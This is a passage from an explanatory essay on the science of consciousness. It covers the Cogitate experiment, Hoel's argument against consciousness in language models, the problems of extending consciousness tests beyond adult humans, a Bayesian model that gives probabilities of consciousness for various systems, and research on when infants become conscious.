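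A more practical reply is that nobody will ever build an unfolded brain. Doerig and colleagues accept this, but point out that the argument also works on a smaller scale, as with the hearing implant. Engineers have trained both feedforward and recurrent networks to play Atari video games at a superhuman level. So the impracticality of unfolding is a reasonable defence for someone who applies a causal theory only to people, whose brains all have loops, but a weak one for someone who applies it to machines, because engineers can build machines with or without feedback to do the same job.

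### The Cogitate experiment

A large experiment tested some of the predictions that causal theories make about human brains. Supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory worked with a neutral group, the Cogitate Consortium, to agree on predictions that would distinguish the theories. They registered the predictions in advance, and the consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

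The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to respond only to a few targets, so most pictures required no report. The researchers recorded brain activity in 120 people with fMRI and in 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

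| | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | The researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain carries information about the picture | At the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Information about its category in both, but little in the prefrontal cortex about some other features, such as which way a face was turned |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no second burst at the front |
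| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | Frontal and sensory areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between frontal and visual areas |

Some of each theory's predictions held, but one that its supporters had considered important failed. Neither theory was refuted, because a workspace theorist can say that people may not have paid attention to the moment when a picture vanished, and an integrated information theorist can say that the recordings were too sparse to detect the synchrony.

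The experiment was also only a limited test of what makes a system conscious. All the pictures were easy to see, so the researchers couldn't compare seeing with not seeing. Lasting activity at the back of the cortex might therefore reflect visual processing that would occur without experience. No one measured Φ, so a prediction could fail because integrated information theorists are wrong about the wiring of the cortex, even if they are right about Φ. And if every prediction had succeeded, Doerig and colleagues could still have said that the causal pattern merely accompanies consciousness in humans.

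### The dispute over scientific standing

The argument about testability became public in September 2023, after the Cogitate researchers presented early results. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory. In March 2025, many of the critics restated their case in *Nature Neuroscience*, arguing that experiments like Cogitate test peripheral claims about the brain but not the theory's core, which includes the claim that a suitable inactive grid would be conscious. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the critics were assuming a rival view, that consciousness depends on what a system does.

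The critics have a good point about the core of the theory, which Barrett and colleagues call the strong version. It identifies experience with a causal structure, and the Cogitate results can't establish that. But "pseudoscience" is a poor description of a theory whose supporters registered predictions with their rivals and then saw some of them fail. The charge is also hard to confine to this theory, because most other theories of consciousness are in a similar position if Kleiner and Hoel are right. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, cites the Cogitate contest as a sign that even careful, well-funded comparisons settle little.

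### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel therefore tries to learn something about consciousness from the requirement of testability alone. He applies it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In outline, he argues:

1. A scientific theory of consciousness must be falsifiable and must not be trivial.
2. A language model's settings stay fixed after training, so some lookup table could give the same output for every input.
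3. No theory that meets these standards could count the lookup table as conscious.
4. If a theory says that the model is conscious and the table isn't, substituting one for the other refutes it. If it says that both are conscious, it depends only on inputs and outputs and is trivial.
5. So no scientific theory could count the model as conscious, and Hoel concludes that it isn't.

For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a table covering every text of 1,000 pieces would have 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, a number with about 4,700 digits. Hoel also offers a more compact substitute, the shortest program that calculates the same function as the model. Such a program exists for any function a computer can calculate, even if nobody can find it. A theory that distinguishes the model from this program is open to refutation by substitution, while a theory that never distinguishes them makes the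 details of the model irrelevant, because the function alone determines the shortest program. Hoel uses this argument to extend the dilemma to higher-order and workspace theories.

Hoel thinks his disproof doesn't apply to people because they learn continually. A fixed table that matches a person's answers today will soon stop matching them, since what she hears today changes how she answers tomorrow. He cites work by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues showing that a fixed feedforward network can't universally substitute for a recurrent one whose connections change. He proposes that a theory of consciousness should be about continual learning itself, and allows that his disproof might not apply to a machine that learned this way.

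Learning probably does not make so sharp a difference. In 1981, Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every course a conversation could take. A similar table, with an entry for every history of inputs a person could have in her lifetime, would also contain everything she would say as a result of learning. Hoel says that language models are much closer to their substitutes than brains are to theirs. That is true in practice, but his argument is about what is possible in principle, so he needs to explain why distance matters.

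The last step is also questionable. If no testable theory could count language models as conscious, they might not be conscious, or science might be unable to find out whether they are. Hoel assumes that a robust scientific theory of consciousness exists, and someone who doubts this can accept every step but the last.

Substitution refutes a theory only if the outputs that stay the same are a reliable guide to experience. Hoel himself doubts that language models' statements can show whether they are conscious, because the models make things up and their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. If their outputs are poor evidence, a theory that treats the model and the table differently doesn't conflict with anything researchers have good reason to believe.

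## Applying a criterion beyond the people it was tested on

Researchers set the PCI cutoff of 0.31 using people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. Applying it to a newborn requires assuming that complexity goes with experience in the same way in a cortex whose connections are still developing, and newborns can't report their experience to confirm this. The extrapolation problem is that researchers most need their measures for beings who can't give the reports used to check those measures in adults.

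A measure that works well in one population can be useless in another. Chandaria and colleagues advise asking first whether the sign can be observed in the new population at all, and then whether it has another explanation. Newborns, for example, can't speak, so speech can't be observed in them. Language models learn to reproduce human conversation, so they would probably talk about pain as people do whether or not they felt any. Figures from human adults are a reasonable starting point only if neither problem arises.

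### How tests differ

Bayne and colleagues compare tests for consciousness along four dimensions: the population a test is for, its sensitivity (the share of conscious beings who pass), its specificity (the share of unconscious beings who fail), and how confident we can be in the estimates of both. Among unresponsive patients, the tennis task has high specificity but lower sensitivity, since a conscious patient may not hear or understand the instruction. Among AI systems, following commands may have high sensitivity but low specificity, because many unconscious systems would pass.

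Confidence in these estimates falls quickly outside the human case. Someone might guess that a test is 90% specific in octopuses, but nobody can find a group of awake octopuses that are certainly unconscious and count how many fail. Doctors can at least check whether patients who pass are more likely to recover. Recovery next month doesn't prove that a patient was conscious today, but it isn't clear what outcome could provide even this much evidence for infants, animals and AI systems.

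The easiest way to defend a new test is to show that it is a variant of a trusted one. The tennis task gets some of its credibility from the older practice of asking patients to squeeze a hand. Bayne and colleagues point out that this defence works only for the population in which the original test is already trusted.

### The specificity problem

A theory of consciousness might seem to avoid the extrapolation problem, since one could simply check whether a newborn or a machine has what the theory requires. But theorists work out these requirements from human brains, which no other system matches exactly. Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, names the difficulty of deciding how closely a system must resemble the human case. A theorist can describe a loop or a workspace at several degrees of abstraction:

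| Description | Loop | Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the human brain | Higher visual areas send signals back to the primary visual cortex | Widespread cortical neurons broadcast information to speech, planning, memory and other systems |
| Any nervous system | Later stages of sensory processing act back on earlier ones | Memory and the control of movement can use the same information |
| Any system | An effect returns to its cause | One part supplies information to many others |

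The first description excludes nearly everything except humans and their close relatives. The last admits the ring of three lights as a loop, and it also admits very simple workspaces. SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022) gives the example of computers that use the Network Time Protocol to synchronise their clocks.

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, explains why it is hard to find a principled limit on how far to loosen the workspace criterion. In adult humans, the workspace supplies systems for speech, planning, reasoning and understanding other people's minds. People who lose language after a stroke evidently remain conscious, so the full set isn't necessary. But if a theorist requires none of these systems, very simple robots will qualify as conscious. To decide which systems matter, she would need to know already which animals and which people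 with brain damage are conscious, which is what she wanted to use the theory to find out.

Evidence from humans can rule out some of the most abstract descriptions. The spinal cord's loops persist through dreamless sleep, so such loops don't seem to be enough for experience, unless the spinal cord has experiences of its own that the sleeper can't report. However, when people always gain and lose certain features together, human evidence can't show which of them matter.

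SelfAwarePatterns lists conservatism, liberalism and incrementalism as responses. A conservative requires a close match and risks excluding conscious beings. A liberal accepts a loose match and may have to count the synchronised computers as conscious. An incrementalist treats the match as a matter of degree, but still has to say which resemblances matter and how much.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes the more radical view that, on global workspace theory, there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious. The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* supports this view by arguing that consciousness seems to be all or nothing, since even a faint voice or a shape in the mist is definitely like something to experience. In humans, broadcasting seems to be all or nothing too. But other animals' receiving systems resemble ours only to some degree, and nothing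 marks the degree of similarity at which experience would begin.

Black objects in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* that the same argument would imply that there are no facts about human consciousness either. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* also rejects the idea that there is nothing to discover beyond healthy adult humans. In other work, Birch defends a conditional version of the worry. If consciousness is a physical property that people can identify only through investigation, several properties may fit the concept equally well, because they occur together in fully conscious humans but not in other animals. A test could then be perfectly reliable in people, while the question of whether an octopus is conscious has no correct answer.

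### Starting from one theory

Despite these difficulties, a researcher could choose the best-supported theory and apply it strictly. Daniel Dennett recommended something like this in 1995: build a theory of human consciousness first, then see which of its features other animals share. Bayne and colleagues note that researchers take at least 22 theories seriously and that the number seems to be growing. They also see a risk of circularity, since a researcher would use the theory to justify a test and the test's results to justify the theory.

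Birch adds a dilemma about how demanding the theory is. There is good evidence that a complete human workspace is sufficient for consciousness, because people who have one can report what they experience, but no other animal has one. A less demanding condition would apply to more animals, but the evidence for it has to come from beings that lack the rest of the human workspace, and they usually can't report anything.

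Merker's midbrain theory illustrates the second half of the dilemma. To show that the midbrain can support consciousness without the cortex, Merker studied children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. He interviewed their carers and analysed thousands of their emails. The children turned towards things and seemed to recognise their siblings and respond to them with emotion. Critics replied that the children had varying amounts of cortex left. Merker also had to infer experience from behaviour before he had a theory that justified the inference, so anyone who doubts such inferences about animals can doubt his evidence for the same reason.

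### Behavioural markers

The opposite approach is to compare behaviour directly, without a theory. The philosopher Michael Tye argues that if pain causes a certain behaviour in people, we may assume it causes the same behaviour in animals unless we have a reason not to. Birch thinks this rule is too generous without some theory to limit it. A nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn to avoid a noxious stimulus, and so can a rat's spinal cord after researchers disconnect it from the brain.

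Birch's own "theory-light" approach lies between these two. It relies on one assumption that many theories share, which he calls the facilitation hypothesis: a cluster of mental abilities is easier to use on something when it is perceived consciously than when it is perceived unconsciously. Researchers would look for such abilities, then test whether they occur together and whether masking removes them.

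Suppose people can learn that a shape predicts a puff of air one second later, and can quickly unlearn this, but only if they see the shape. When a mask hides a shape they have long associated with the puff, they still blink. Researchers could then show bees masked and unmasked shapes. If masking stopped bees from learning and quickly unlearning the association but spared their equivalent of the blink, bees would show the division that separates conscious from unconscious perception in people. This would be better evidence of consciousness than a list of clever things bees can do, because a robot could do clever things without showing this division.

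The approach still has Block's problem, because abilities that disappear under masking show only that information is available for use. Integrated information theorists may not accept the abilities as evidence, since a feedforward network could have them. If an animal lacks the cluster, that shows little about whether it is conscious, because the hypothesis is only that consciousness helps with these abilities, not that it always produces them.

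Pennartz and colleagues also rely on agreement among several signs. They propose six, including goal-directed behaviour, memory for particular events and susceptibility to illusions, and combine the scores into a graded assessment that they compare to the Glasgow Coma Scale. Agreement among signs is informative only if they would not all fail for the same reason. On the Glasgow scale, a conscious person with locked-in syndrome gets the lowest score for both speech and movement because paralysis prevents both.

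Shevlin defends a modified version of Birch's proposal, the "modest theoretical approach", in which theories and behavioural findings correct each other.

### Consciousness as a natural kind

Bayne and colleagues prefer to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of copper do. Their strategy takes the way thermometers were developed and applies it across many populations instead of one. Researchers begin with several tests that agree in adults who can report. They apply these tests to a neighbouring population, such as unresponsive patients, and add any new tests that suit it. They then trust each test more or less depending on whether it still agrees with the others, and this revision also applies to its use in the original adults. Finally, they apply the revised tests to a more distant population.

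When tests conflict, the researchers have to decide which one is wrong. Suppose a patient passes the tennis task but shows no sign of following the plot of a film. Say that 40% of conscious patients and 2% of unconscious ones pass the tennis task, while 50% of conscious patients and 5% of unconscious ones pass the film test. If the tests err independently, her results multiply the odds that she is conscious by

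(0.40 / 0.02) × (0.50 / 0.95) ≈ 10.5.

Passing the tennis task multiplies the odds that a patient is conscious by 20, and failing the film test roughly halves those odds. When a patient passes the first and fails the second, the better explanation is that the film test missed a conscious patient. The same calculation for an octopus would need comparable figures for octopuses, which nobody has.

It isn't obvious which populations are neighbours. If closeness depends on ancestry, human newborns come before adult octopuses, but a measure based on cognitive abilities might reverse the order. The strategy also favours human-like experience, since every test is ultimately derived from tests on people. If consciousness has a different underlying nature in machines than in humans, researchers could follow the method perfectly and never find it in machines.

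Bayne and colleagues reply that there is no evidence yet of more than one underlying nature, and that any method has to start from cases people agree on. They are encouraged that measures of brain complexity work across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. That success supports extending the measures to other human brains, but it is weaker support for extending them to octopuses, and weaker still for computers.

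### Five levels of description

Chandaria and colleagues do not choose one theory. They sort theories by how much detail a description of a system must keep in order to settle whether it is conscious, and distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the description covers | Theories that stop here | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour | Inputs and outputs | Behaviourism | What the system reports matches what it does next |
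| 2. Computation | The algorithm, on any hardware | Workspace and higher-order theories, as usually understood | The system monitors its own processing |
| 3. Intrinsic causal structure | How physical parts constrain one another | Integrated information theory | Physical parts influence each other in both directions at once |
| 4. Organism | Self-maintenance and regulation of the body | Seth's theory | The system senses its own bodily condition |
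| 5. Organism with environment | The coupling between body and surroundings | Enactivism, on which experience consists in such coupling | The system's actions systematically change what it senses |

Each level leaves out details that the next one includes. The two tollbooth circuits match at levels 1 and 2 because they behave alike and go through the same abstract states, but they differ at level 3 because only one has feedback. The critical level is the coarsest one that keeps everything relevant to consciousness. Some theorists also require a particular material, such as living cells. Chandaria and colleagues treat this requirement as an extra condition on a level, so that an indicator counts only if the right material produces it.

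The levels help with the specificity problem by showing where different theorists stop abstracting, but they don't solve it, because the same problem arises within each level. For example, two theorists who agree that consciousness depends on computation may still disagree about whether synchronised computers have a workspace.

### A Bayesian model of the levels

Chandaria and colleagues use the levels to calculate a probability of consciousness. For each level, their model estimates the probability that a system has the organisation that theorists at that level consider sufficient. The model uses 37 indicators, and evidence at one level also changes the estimates at the others. In the main version, a system that has the organisation at one level has an 80% chance of having it at the next coarser level, and a system that lacks it has a 20% chance.

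A stricter version raises the 80% to 100%. That is too strong, because a person completely paralysed by a drug can have the right computations without any of the behaviour.

The last step averages the five probabilities, weighting each by the probability that its level is the critical one:

P(conscious) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + w₄P₄ + w₅P₅.

Chandaria and colleagues applied the model to several systems, using three sets of weights. For language models, they considered how the evidence would be read by an optimist, who accepts most of the indicators at levels 1 and 2, and by a sceptic, who accepts only that these systems can pass conversational tests.

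| System | Equal weights | Levels 1 and 2 at 40% each | Levels 4 and 5 at 40% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, optimist's reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model, sceptic's reading | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Chandaria and colleagues warn that the spread for language models, from below 0.01 to about 0.8, shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an empirical range for the probability that the models are conscious. They also made up the fly's indicators to illustrate the method, so 0.913 is not a finding about flies. The results for the human and the thermostat are only a basic check because the human has every indicator by assumption and the thermostat has two.

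The extreme values are partly due to how the model counts evidence. It treats the indicators at each level as independent, given whether the system has the relevant organisation, although Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap. Seven independent indicators that each triple the odds would together multiply them by 3⁷, or 2,187, but if all seven are signs of the same feature, the odds should only triple. The model also uses the same human-based figures for how informative each indicator is when it assesses the fly, the language model and the thermostat, so it assumes that the extrapolation problem does not arise.

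Chandaria and colleagues explain the gap between the fly and the optimist's language model by saying that detailed organisation makes coarser organisation likely, but not the reverse. The 80% and 20% links don't produce this asymmetry by themselves. If organisation at each of two neighbouring levels starts out 50% likely, certainty about either one raises the probability of the other to 80%. The gap probably comes more from the indicators. The fly has about half of those at each of the three coarsest levels, while the language model has almost none at the three most detailed levels.

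### What could justify the weights

A smaller example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a talking machine has a 0.7 probability of being conscious by a criterion based on report, 0.05 by a causal criterion and 0.01 by one based on living organisms. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is

(0.5 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.37.

With the weights reversed, it is

(0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.16.

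Nobody has learned anything new about the machine between the two calculations.

One proposal is to weight each test by how much support the theory behind it has among consciousness researchers. Bayne and colleagues consider this a useful way to combine results but doubt that it would produce broad agreement. The weights would also depend on which researchers were surveyed. Chandaria and colleagues expect a computer scientist to favour computation and a biologist influenced by Seth to favour the organism. Surveying a higher proportion of biologists would therefore change the weights without providing better evidence about machines.

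Human cases can justify some changes to the weights. Chandaria and colleagues take complete paralysis as a reason to put little weight on behaviour. Dreams similarly count against requiring a present loop through the environment, though not against requiring a past one. A human case that separates computation from causal structure is much harder to find. If Doerig and colleagues are right, no experiment on inputs and outputs could separate them, and the choice between levels 2 and 3 would rest on philosophical argument.

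The model cannot learn the weights from the systems it assesses, because Chandaria and colleagues assume that evidence about a system does not bear on which level is critical. The natural-kind strategy allows such learning. If tests based on causal structure kept giving the same results as the other tests in one population after another, researchers would have some reason to give causal structure more weight. The agreement would have to extend well beyond humans to justify much confidence about the talking machine.

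Without agreed weights, giving the three verdicts separately is more informative than averaging them. The average could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.7, depending on the weights, and nobody who accepts just one of the criteria would give 0.37. Separate figures also let readers see which new evidence would matter. For example, if engineers rebuilt the machine on hardware with dense physical feedback, the causal verdict might rise sharply while the verdict based on report stayed at 0.7.

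## Newborns and infants

Most newborns will eventually be able to describe their experiences, but they will not remember being newborns, so their later reports cannot show whether they had experiences at that age. This limits their apparent value as an early case for the step-by-step strategy that Bayne and colleagues recommend.

In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned people at two conferences in 2025. Of the 247 who replied, 75% said newborns typically are conscious and 9% said they aren't. Only about a fifth of those registered replied, and one conference was about infants, so the figures may not represent researchers in general. About 60% considered behaviour a good guide to infant consciousness, and nearly as many said the same of signs in the brain, but only 30% did so for theories.

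### Awake outside the womb

Newborns are awake for part of each day, whereas fetuses spend most of their time asleep, partly because chemicals in the womb sedate them. In *What Do Babies Really Know?*, Koch suggests that a fetus may feel no more than an adult does in dreamless sleep, and that birth may trigger its first experience.

Attributing consciousness by arousal alone could give different answers for a baby born ten weeks early and a fetus of the same age, even though their brains are very similar. The baby spends some time awake with its eyes open, while the fetus mostly sleeps. Birth has changed the baby's state but can't have immediately rewired its cortex. So birth may explain when a baby that already has the capacity for consciousness first becomes conscious, but it doesn't explain how the baby got that capacity.

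Infants may also need sensations from the body to stay awake. In *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?*, Frohlich cites research in which infants' brain activity came to resemble sleep after spinal anaesthesia, which blocks most of these sensations. He thinks a fetus whose senses have not yet connected to the cortex is even less likely to be conscious.

### Late responses to faces and sounds

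In *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants*, Kouider, Stahlhut and colleagues (2013) looked for a sign of access that requires no instructions. They recorded EEG from 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months while showing them faces, and used visual masks to vary how easy the faces were to see. In adults, early brain responses grow steadily as a face becomes more visible, but a later response jumps at about the point where people start to report seeing it. The infants had a late wave with a similar jump. It began about 900 milliseconds after the face appeared in the youngest group and about 750 milliseconds after in the older groups, compared with about 300 milliseconds for the adult P3b.

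The jump is better evidence than a late wave alone, because a simple reaction to faces would probably grow gradually. But Cohen and colleagues later found that the P3b disappears when adults see faces without having to report them, and the infants had nothing to report either. Their wave may therefore not be a slow P3b, or they may have kept thinking about the faces unprompted, like Block's bored monkey. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* also links the wave to recognition memory.

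Victor Lamme told The Scientist, for *Visual Consciousness Emerges*, that the result suggests infants have "some sense of knowing that they see a face". On his own theory, they could see the face consciously without knowing that they did. The experiment included no infants younger than five months. Tononi and Koch question whether the absence of such a wave would mean that newborns experience nothing. The delay makes that inference risky, because someone who looked for the wave only at 300 milliseconds would have missed it in all three groups.

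Researchers have used sounds to test younger babies. They repeatedly play four identical tones followed by a different one, so that a listener comes to expect the different ending. Occasionally they play five identical tones, which surprises only a listener who has learned the pattern across sequences. Attentive adults respond to this with a late wave of brain activity. *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* (Passos-Ferreira, 2024) cites similar responses in three-month-olds, awake newborns and fetuses older than 35 weeks.

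She considers this significant evidence that newborns are conscious, partly because she knows of no case in which an unconscious person detected the longer pattern. However, Tzovara and colleagues (2015) reported in *Neural detection of complex sound sequences in the absence of consciousness* that the brains of some comatose patients did detect it. If those patients were unconscious, detecting the pattern shows that a brain can remember it, but doesn't show that the person consciously hears it.

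Passos-Ferreira also cites an experiment on attention. When adults notice one picture in a rapid series, they often miss another that follows within half a second. Five-month-olds missed a face shown about a second after another. In adults, this lapse occurs only if they consciously saw the first picture. The infants' lapse may also depend on consciously seeing the first face, but it could instead come from a limit on unconscious processing. If infants are conscious, their experience may also change more slowly than adults' does. Trinity College Dublin's *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness* describes infants as aware of fewer things at once than adults and slower to grasp what is in front of them.

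### Infants who ask for help

Evidence of metacognitive access comes mostly from older infants. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, hid a toy and made 20-month-olds wait before pointing to where it was. Some of the infants could look to a parent for help. These infants asked more often when the choice was difficult and made fewer mistakes than infants who had to decide alone. In another experiment, Goupil and Kouider found that 18-month-olds searched longer after choosing the right hiding place than after choosing the wrong one, even though they had not yet seen the toy.

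Asking for help is close to a report, because the infant deliberately signals that she is unsure. But she may be responding to her own hesitation, without representing herself as having forgotten. Some higher-order theorists would consider this enough, while others would require something like a thought about her own memory. Her uncertainty is also about where a toy is, not whether she is seeing anything. Newborns can't point or search, so the experiments can't show whether they monitor themselves in this way.

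### Connections before and after birth

Most neuroscientists think that human consciousness requires the cortex to work together with the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to it. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) dates the connections between them to about week 25 of pregnancy, and other estimates range from 24 to 26 weeks. Before then, almost no sensory signals reach the cortex. If experience requires these signals, or the loops between thalamus and cortex, it could not begin before these connections form. It may begin much later, because the first connections may not be enough to support it.

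Hu, Cusack and Naci (2022), in *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, found that newborns already have the main features of brain networks that combine information from the senses and other systems, although these networks are still immature. One of them is the default-mode network, but its presence doesn't establish whether newborns are conscious, just as it doesn't for surgically disconnected hemispheres.

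Evidence about feedback in the visual system is less favourable to early consciousness. If four dots surround a picture and remain briefly after it disappears, adults may fail to see the picture. Nakashima and colleagues (2021) found that infants under seven months still perceived it. They inferred that feedback, which the dots would normally disrupt, is immature at that age. Passos-Ferreira considers three explanations:

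1. Young infants lack the necessary feedback and therefore have no visual experience.
2. Visual experience doesn't require feedback, so recurrent processing theory is wrong.
3. Young infants have early feedback between visual areas, which is enough for experience, but lack later feedback from frontal and parietal areas, which is what the dots disrupt.

Recurrent processing theorists will probably prefer the third explanation, but they would then lose some of their evidence, because Lamme's masking experiments would no longer show what happens when loops within visual areas fail. The first explanation has a different problem, because Michel's principle that people are more likely to be conscious of what they perceive well would favour the younger infants, who perceived a picture that older ones missed.

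Measurements of complexity are also hard to interpret. Medical Xpress' *Complexity of brain activity found to decrease with fetal maturation* (2024) reports Frohlich and colleagues' finding that the complexity of brain activity fell as fetuses matured and kept falling after birth, and that it fell faster in males. Frohlich says they did not expect this, and other researchers have found that complexity rises in the weeks after birth. If complexity measured consciousness at every age, Frohlich's result would suggest that fetuses are more conscious than newborns. But a signal can be complex merely because it is disorderly, and Frohlich's team think that connections become more orderly as the brain matures.

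PCI is less sensitive to disorder because averaging removes most of the activity unrelated to the magnetic pulse. Janet Eyre and colleagues have applied magnetic pulses to newborns' brains, but they recorded responses in the muscles to study the pathways that control movement. Nobody seems to have published a PCI value for an infant. In *Not with a "zap" but with a "beep"* (2023), Frohlich and colleagues propose replacing the pulse with sounds, flashes or smells and measuring the complexity of the brain's response.

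Measuring the brain's response to a sound is more practical before birth than using a magnetic pulse, because sound can reach a fetus. But the signal has to pass through the ear and brainstem, so a deaf infant could score low whether or not she was conscious. A magnetic pulse avoids that problem because it acts on the cortex directly. Researchers would also need a new cutoff for responses to sound, and they couldn't use infants to set it because infants can't report their experiences.

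### When experience begins on each theory

Passos-Ferreira's 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts theories by when they imply consciousness begins. The ages in the table also depend on assumptions about infants' brains.

| View | What has to develop | When consciousness probably begins |
|---|---|---|
| Midbrain views, such as Merker's | The upper brainstem | Possibly before 24 weeks of pregnancy |
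| Integrated information theory | Enough causal integration | By birth |
| Global workspace theory | A working system for sharing information | Around birth, if weak and slow responses count |
| Arousal view | Wakefulness and new sensory input | At birth |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback within sensory areas | Six or seven months after birth, or earlier if masking disrupts other feedback |
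| Higher-order theories | Representation of one's own states | About a year after birth, or earlier if simple monitoring is enough |

The last date comes from Perner and Dienes (2003), who tentatively put the beginning of conscious awareness at 12 to 15 months in *Developmental aspects of consciousness*. Only 16 of Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's 247 respondents thought that consciousness begins at six months or later, while 54 considered higher-order theories promising. So at least 38 people found these theories promising without choosing so late a date. Perhaps they think that very simple self-monitoring is enough for consciousness, or they don't apply the theories strictly to infants.

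Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in the cradle*, make the case for early onset. ScienceAlert lists their four lines of evidence: connections across the brain, signs of attention, the combining of information from different senses, and responses to surprise. The argument can be put like this:

1. In adults, these features are associated with consciousness.
2. Infants have immature versions of them at birth or soon afterwards.
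3. Immature versions are evidence of consciousness in infants too.
4. So infants are probably conscious from around birth.

A late-onset theorist can accept the first two steps and reject the third. Adults who have these features can also think about their own mental states, and that ability might be what makes them conscious. Bayne and Frohlich's team reject the premise that experience requires such sophisticated thought. Frohlich points out that adults absorbed in music or exercise have experiences without a sense of self. Rosenthal's reply about the absorbed pianist would also apply to these adults, but it is harder to apply to newborns, because a higher-order theorist would have to show that newborns can represent their own experiences at all.

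Infants might have a simpler kind of self-awareness earlier. In *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development*, Philippe Rochat argues that newborns have an implicit awareness of their bodies, which becomes explicit by the second year. But telling one's own body from other things doesn't necessarily involve representing one's mental states.

Frohlich and Bayne (2025) have since recommended looking for clusters of markers of consciousness. But the late responses to faces and tones might all come from one unconscious process that holds information in memory. If so, finding several of these responses would be little more evidence of consciousness than finding one.

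Other critics argue in *The forgotten body* that the early-onset case gives too much weight to the cortex. They say Bayne and Frohlich's team tacitly treat cortical activity as both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Anyone who denies that it is necessary could place the start of experience before the cortex is connected.

### Regulation and agency in newborns

On UBCAT, when an infant becomes conscious depends on when it begins to regulate itself by acting on its surroundings. When a newborn gets cold, its body burns brown fat to make heat. UBCAT classes this as regulation that the environment modulates, because burning fat doesn't change the room or the baby's place in it.

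Feeding seems to count as agency through the environment. A hungry newborn turns towards a touch on its cheek and sucks, and the milk raises its blood sugar, much as moving to a warm rock raises a lizard's temperature. A fetus gets sugar through the placenta whatever it does. On this reading, UBCAT implies that newborns are conscious and that consciousness begins around birth. But its proponents also describe a "proto-conscious" stage, and could place newborns there if turning and sucking are only reflexes. They present early development as a test that could refute the theory, but for the test to work they need to say in advance which kinds of behaviour count as agency.

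Newborns can learn to act for a result. DeCasper and Fifer (1980), in *Of Human Bonding*, let ten newborns control a tape recorder by sucking on a teat. Half heard their mother's voice when they paused for longer than usual between bursts of sucking, and a stranger's voice when they paused for less. For the other half, this was reversed. Eight of the ten changed their pauses in the direction that played their mother's voice. General excitement can't easily explain this, because some had to slow down and others to speed up.

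A related experiment is easier to explain without assuming agency. Neuroscience News' *How Babies Unravel the Origin of Conscious Awareness and Purpose* describes infants with one foot tied to a mobile, so that each kick moved it. Scott Kelso and colleagues think that, at some level of coordination, infants recognise that they are causing the motion. But the motion might just excite them, so that they kick harder, which moves the mobile more and excites them further.

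DeCasper and Fifer's result may not satisfy UBCAT either, because hearing a voice doesn't obviously help keep a baby's body within safe bounds. Siqueland and Lipsitt's 1966 experiment comes closer. Newborns turned towards a touch on the cheek more often when turning brought them sugar water, so the movement was partly flexible and related to their needs. This strengthens the case that newborns meet UBCAT's definition of agency. It doesn't show that meeting the definition implies having experiences, because a rat's spinal cord can also learn to avoid a noxious stimulus when disconnected from the brain.

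### Children with almost no cortex

Dates for the start of consciousness that depend on the thalamus and cortex would be too late if a child could be conscious without a cortex. *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne, 1999) described four children aged 5 to 17 who were born with almost no cortex or none. They could tell familiar people from strangers, preferred some music to other music, responded with appropriate emotion and learned associations, although standard theory implied that they would remain in a vegetative state. Shewmon and colleagues suggested that lower parts of the brain had taken over some of the missing cortex's functions. They also thought that more such children might develop these abilities if doctors and carers didn't assume from the start that they couldn't.

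Merker's evidence came partly from a week he spent with five families of children with hydranencephaly, who were between ten months and five years old. Some of the children kicked hanging objects to make a noise or pressed switches to start favourite toys, and showed pleasure when it worked. Under UBCAT, these actions would probably be better evidence than turning towards a sound, although starting a toy doesn't meet a bodily need.

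Critics pointed to the children's remaining cortex, but Merker argued that it doesn't match their abilities. It often includes part of the visual cortex, yet the children tend to hear better than they see. This makes it less likely that the remaining cortex fully explains their abilities, but a small piece of working cortex might still contribute to experience in ways that a structural scan wouldn't reveal.

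Carers know a child well enough to notice subtle responses, but they may also read too much into a smile because they have strong reasons to hope that the child recognises them. Video recordings can help by letting strangers judge the responses without knowing what caused them. Even well-documented recognition and learning might be unconscious, as some of the abilities of people with blindsight seem to be. Appropriate pleasure, recognition and action are harder to dismiss together than separately, and together they make it unreasonable to confidently deny that the child is conscious.

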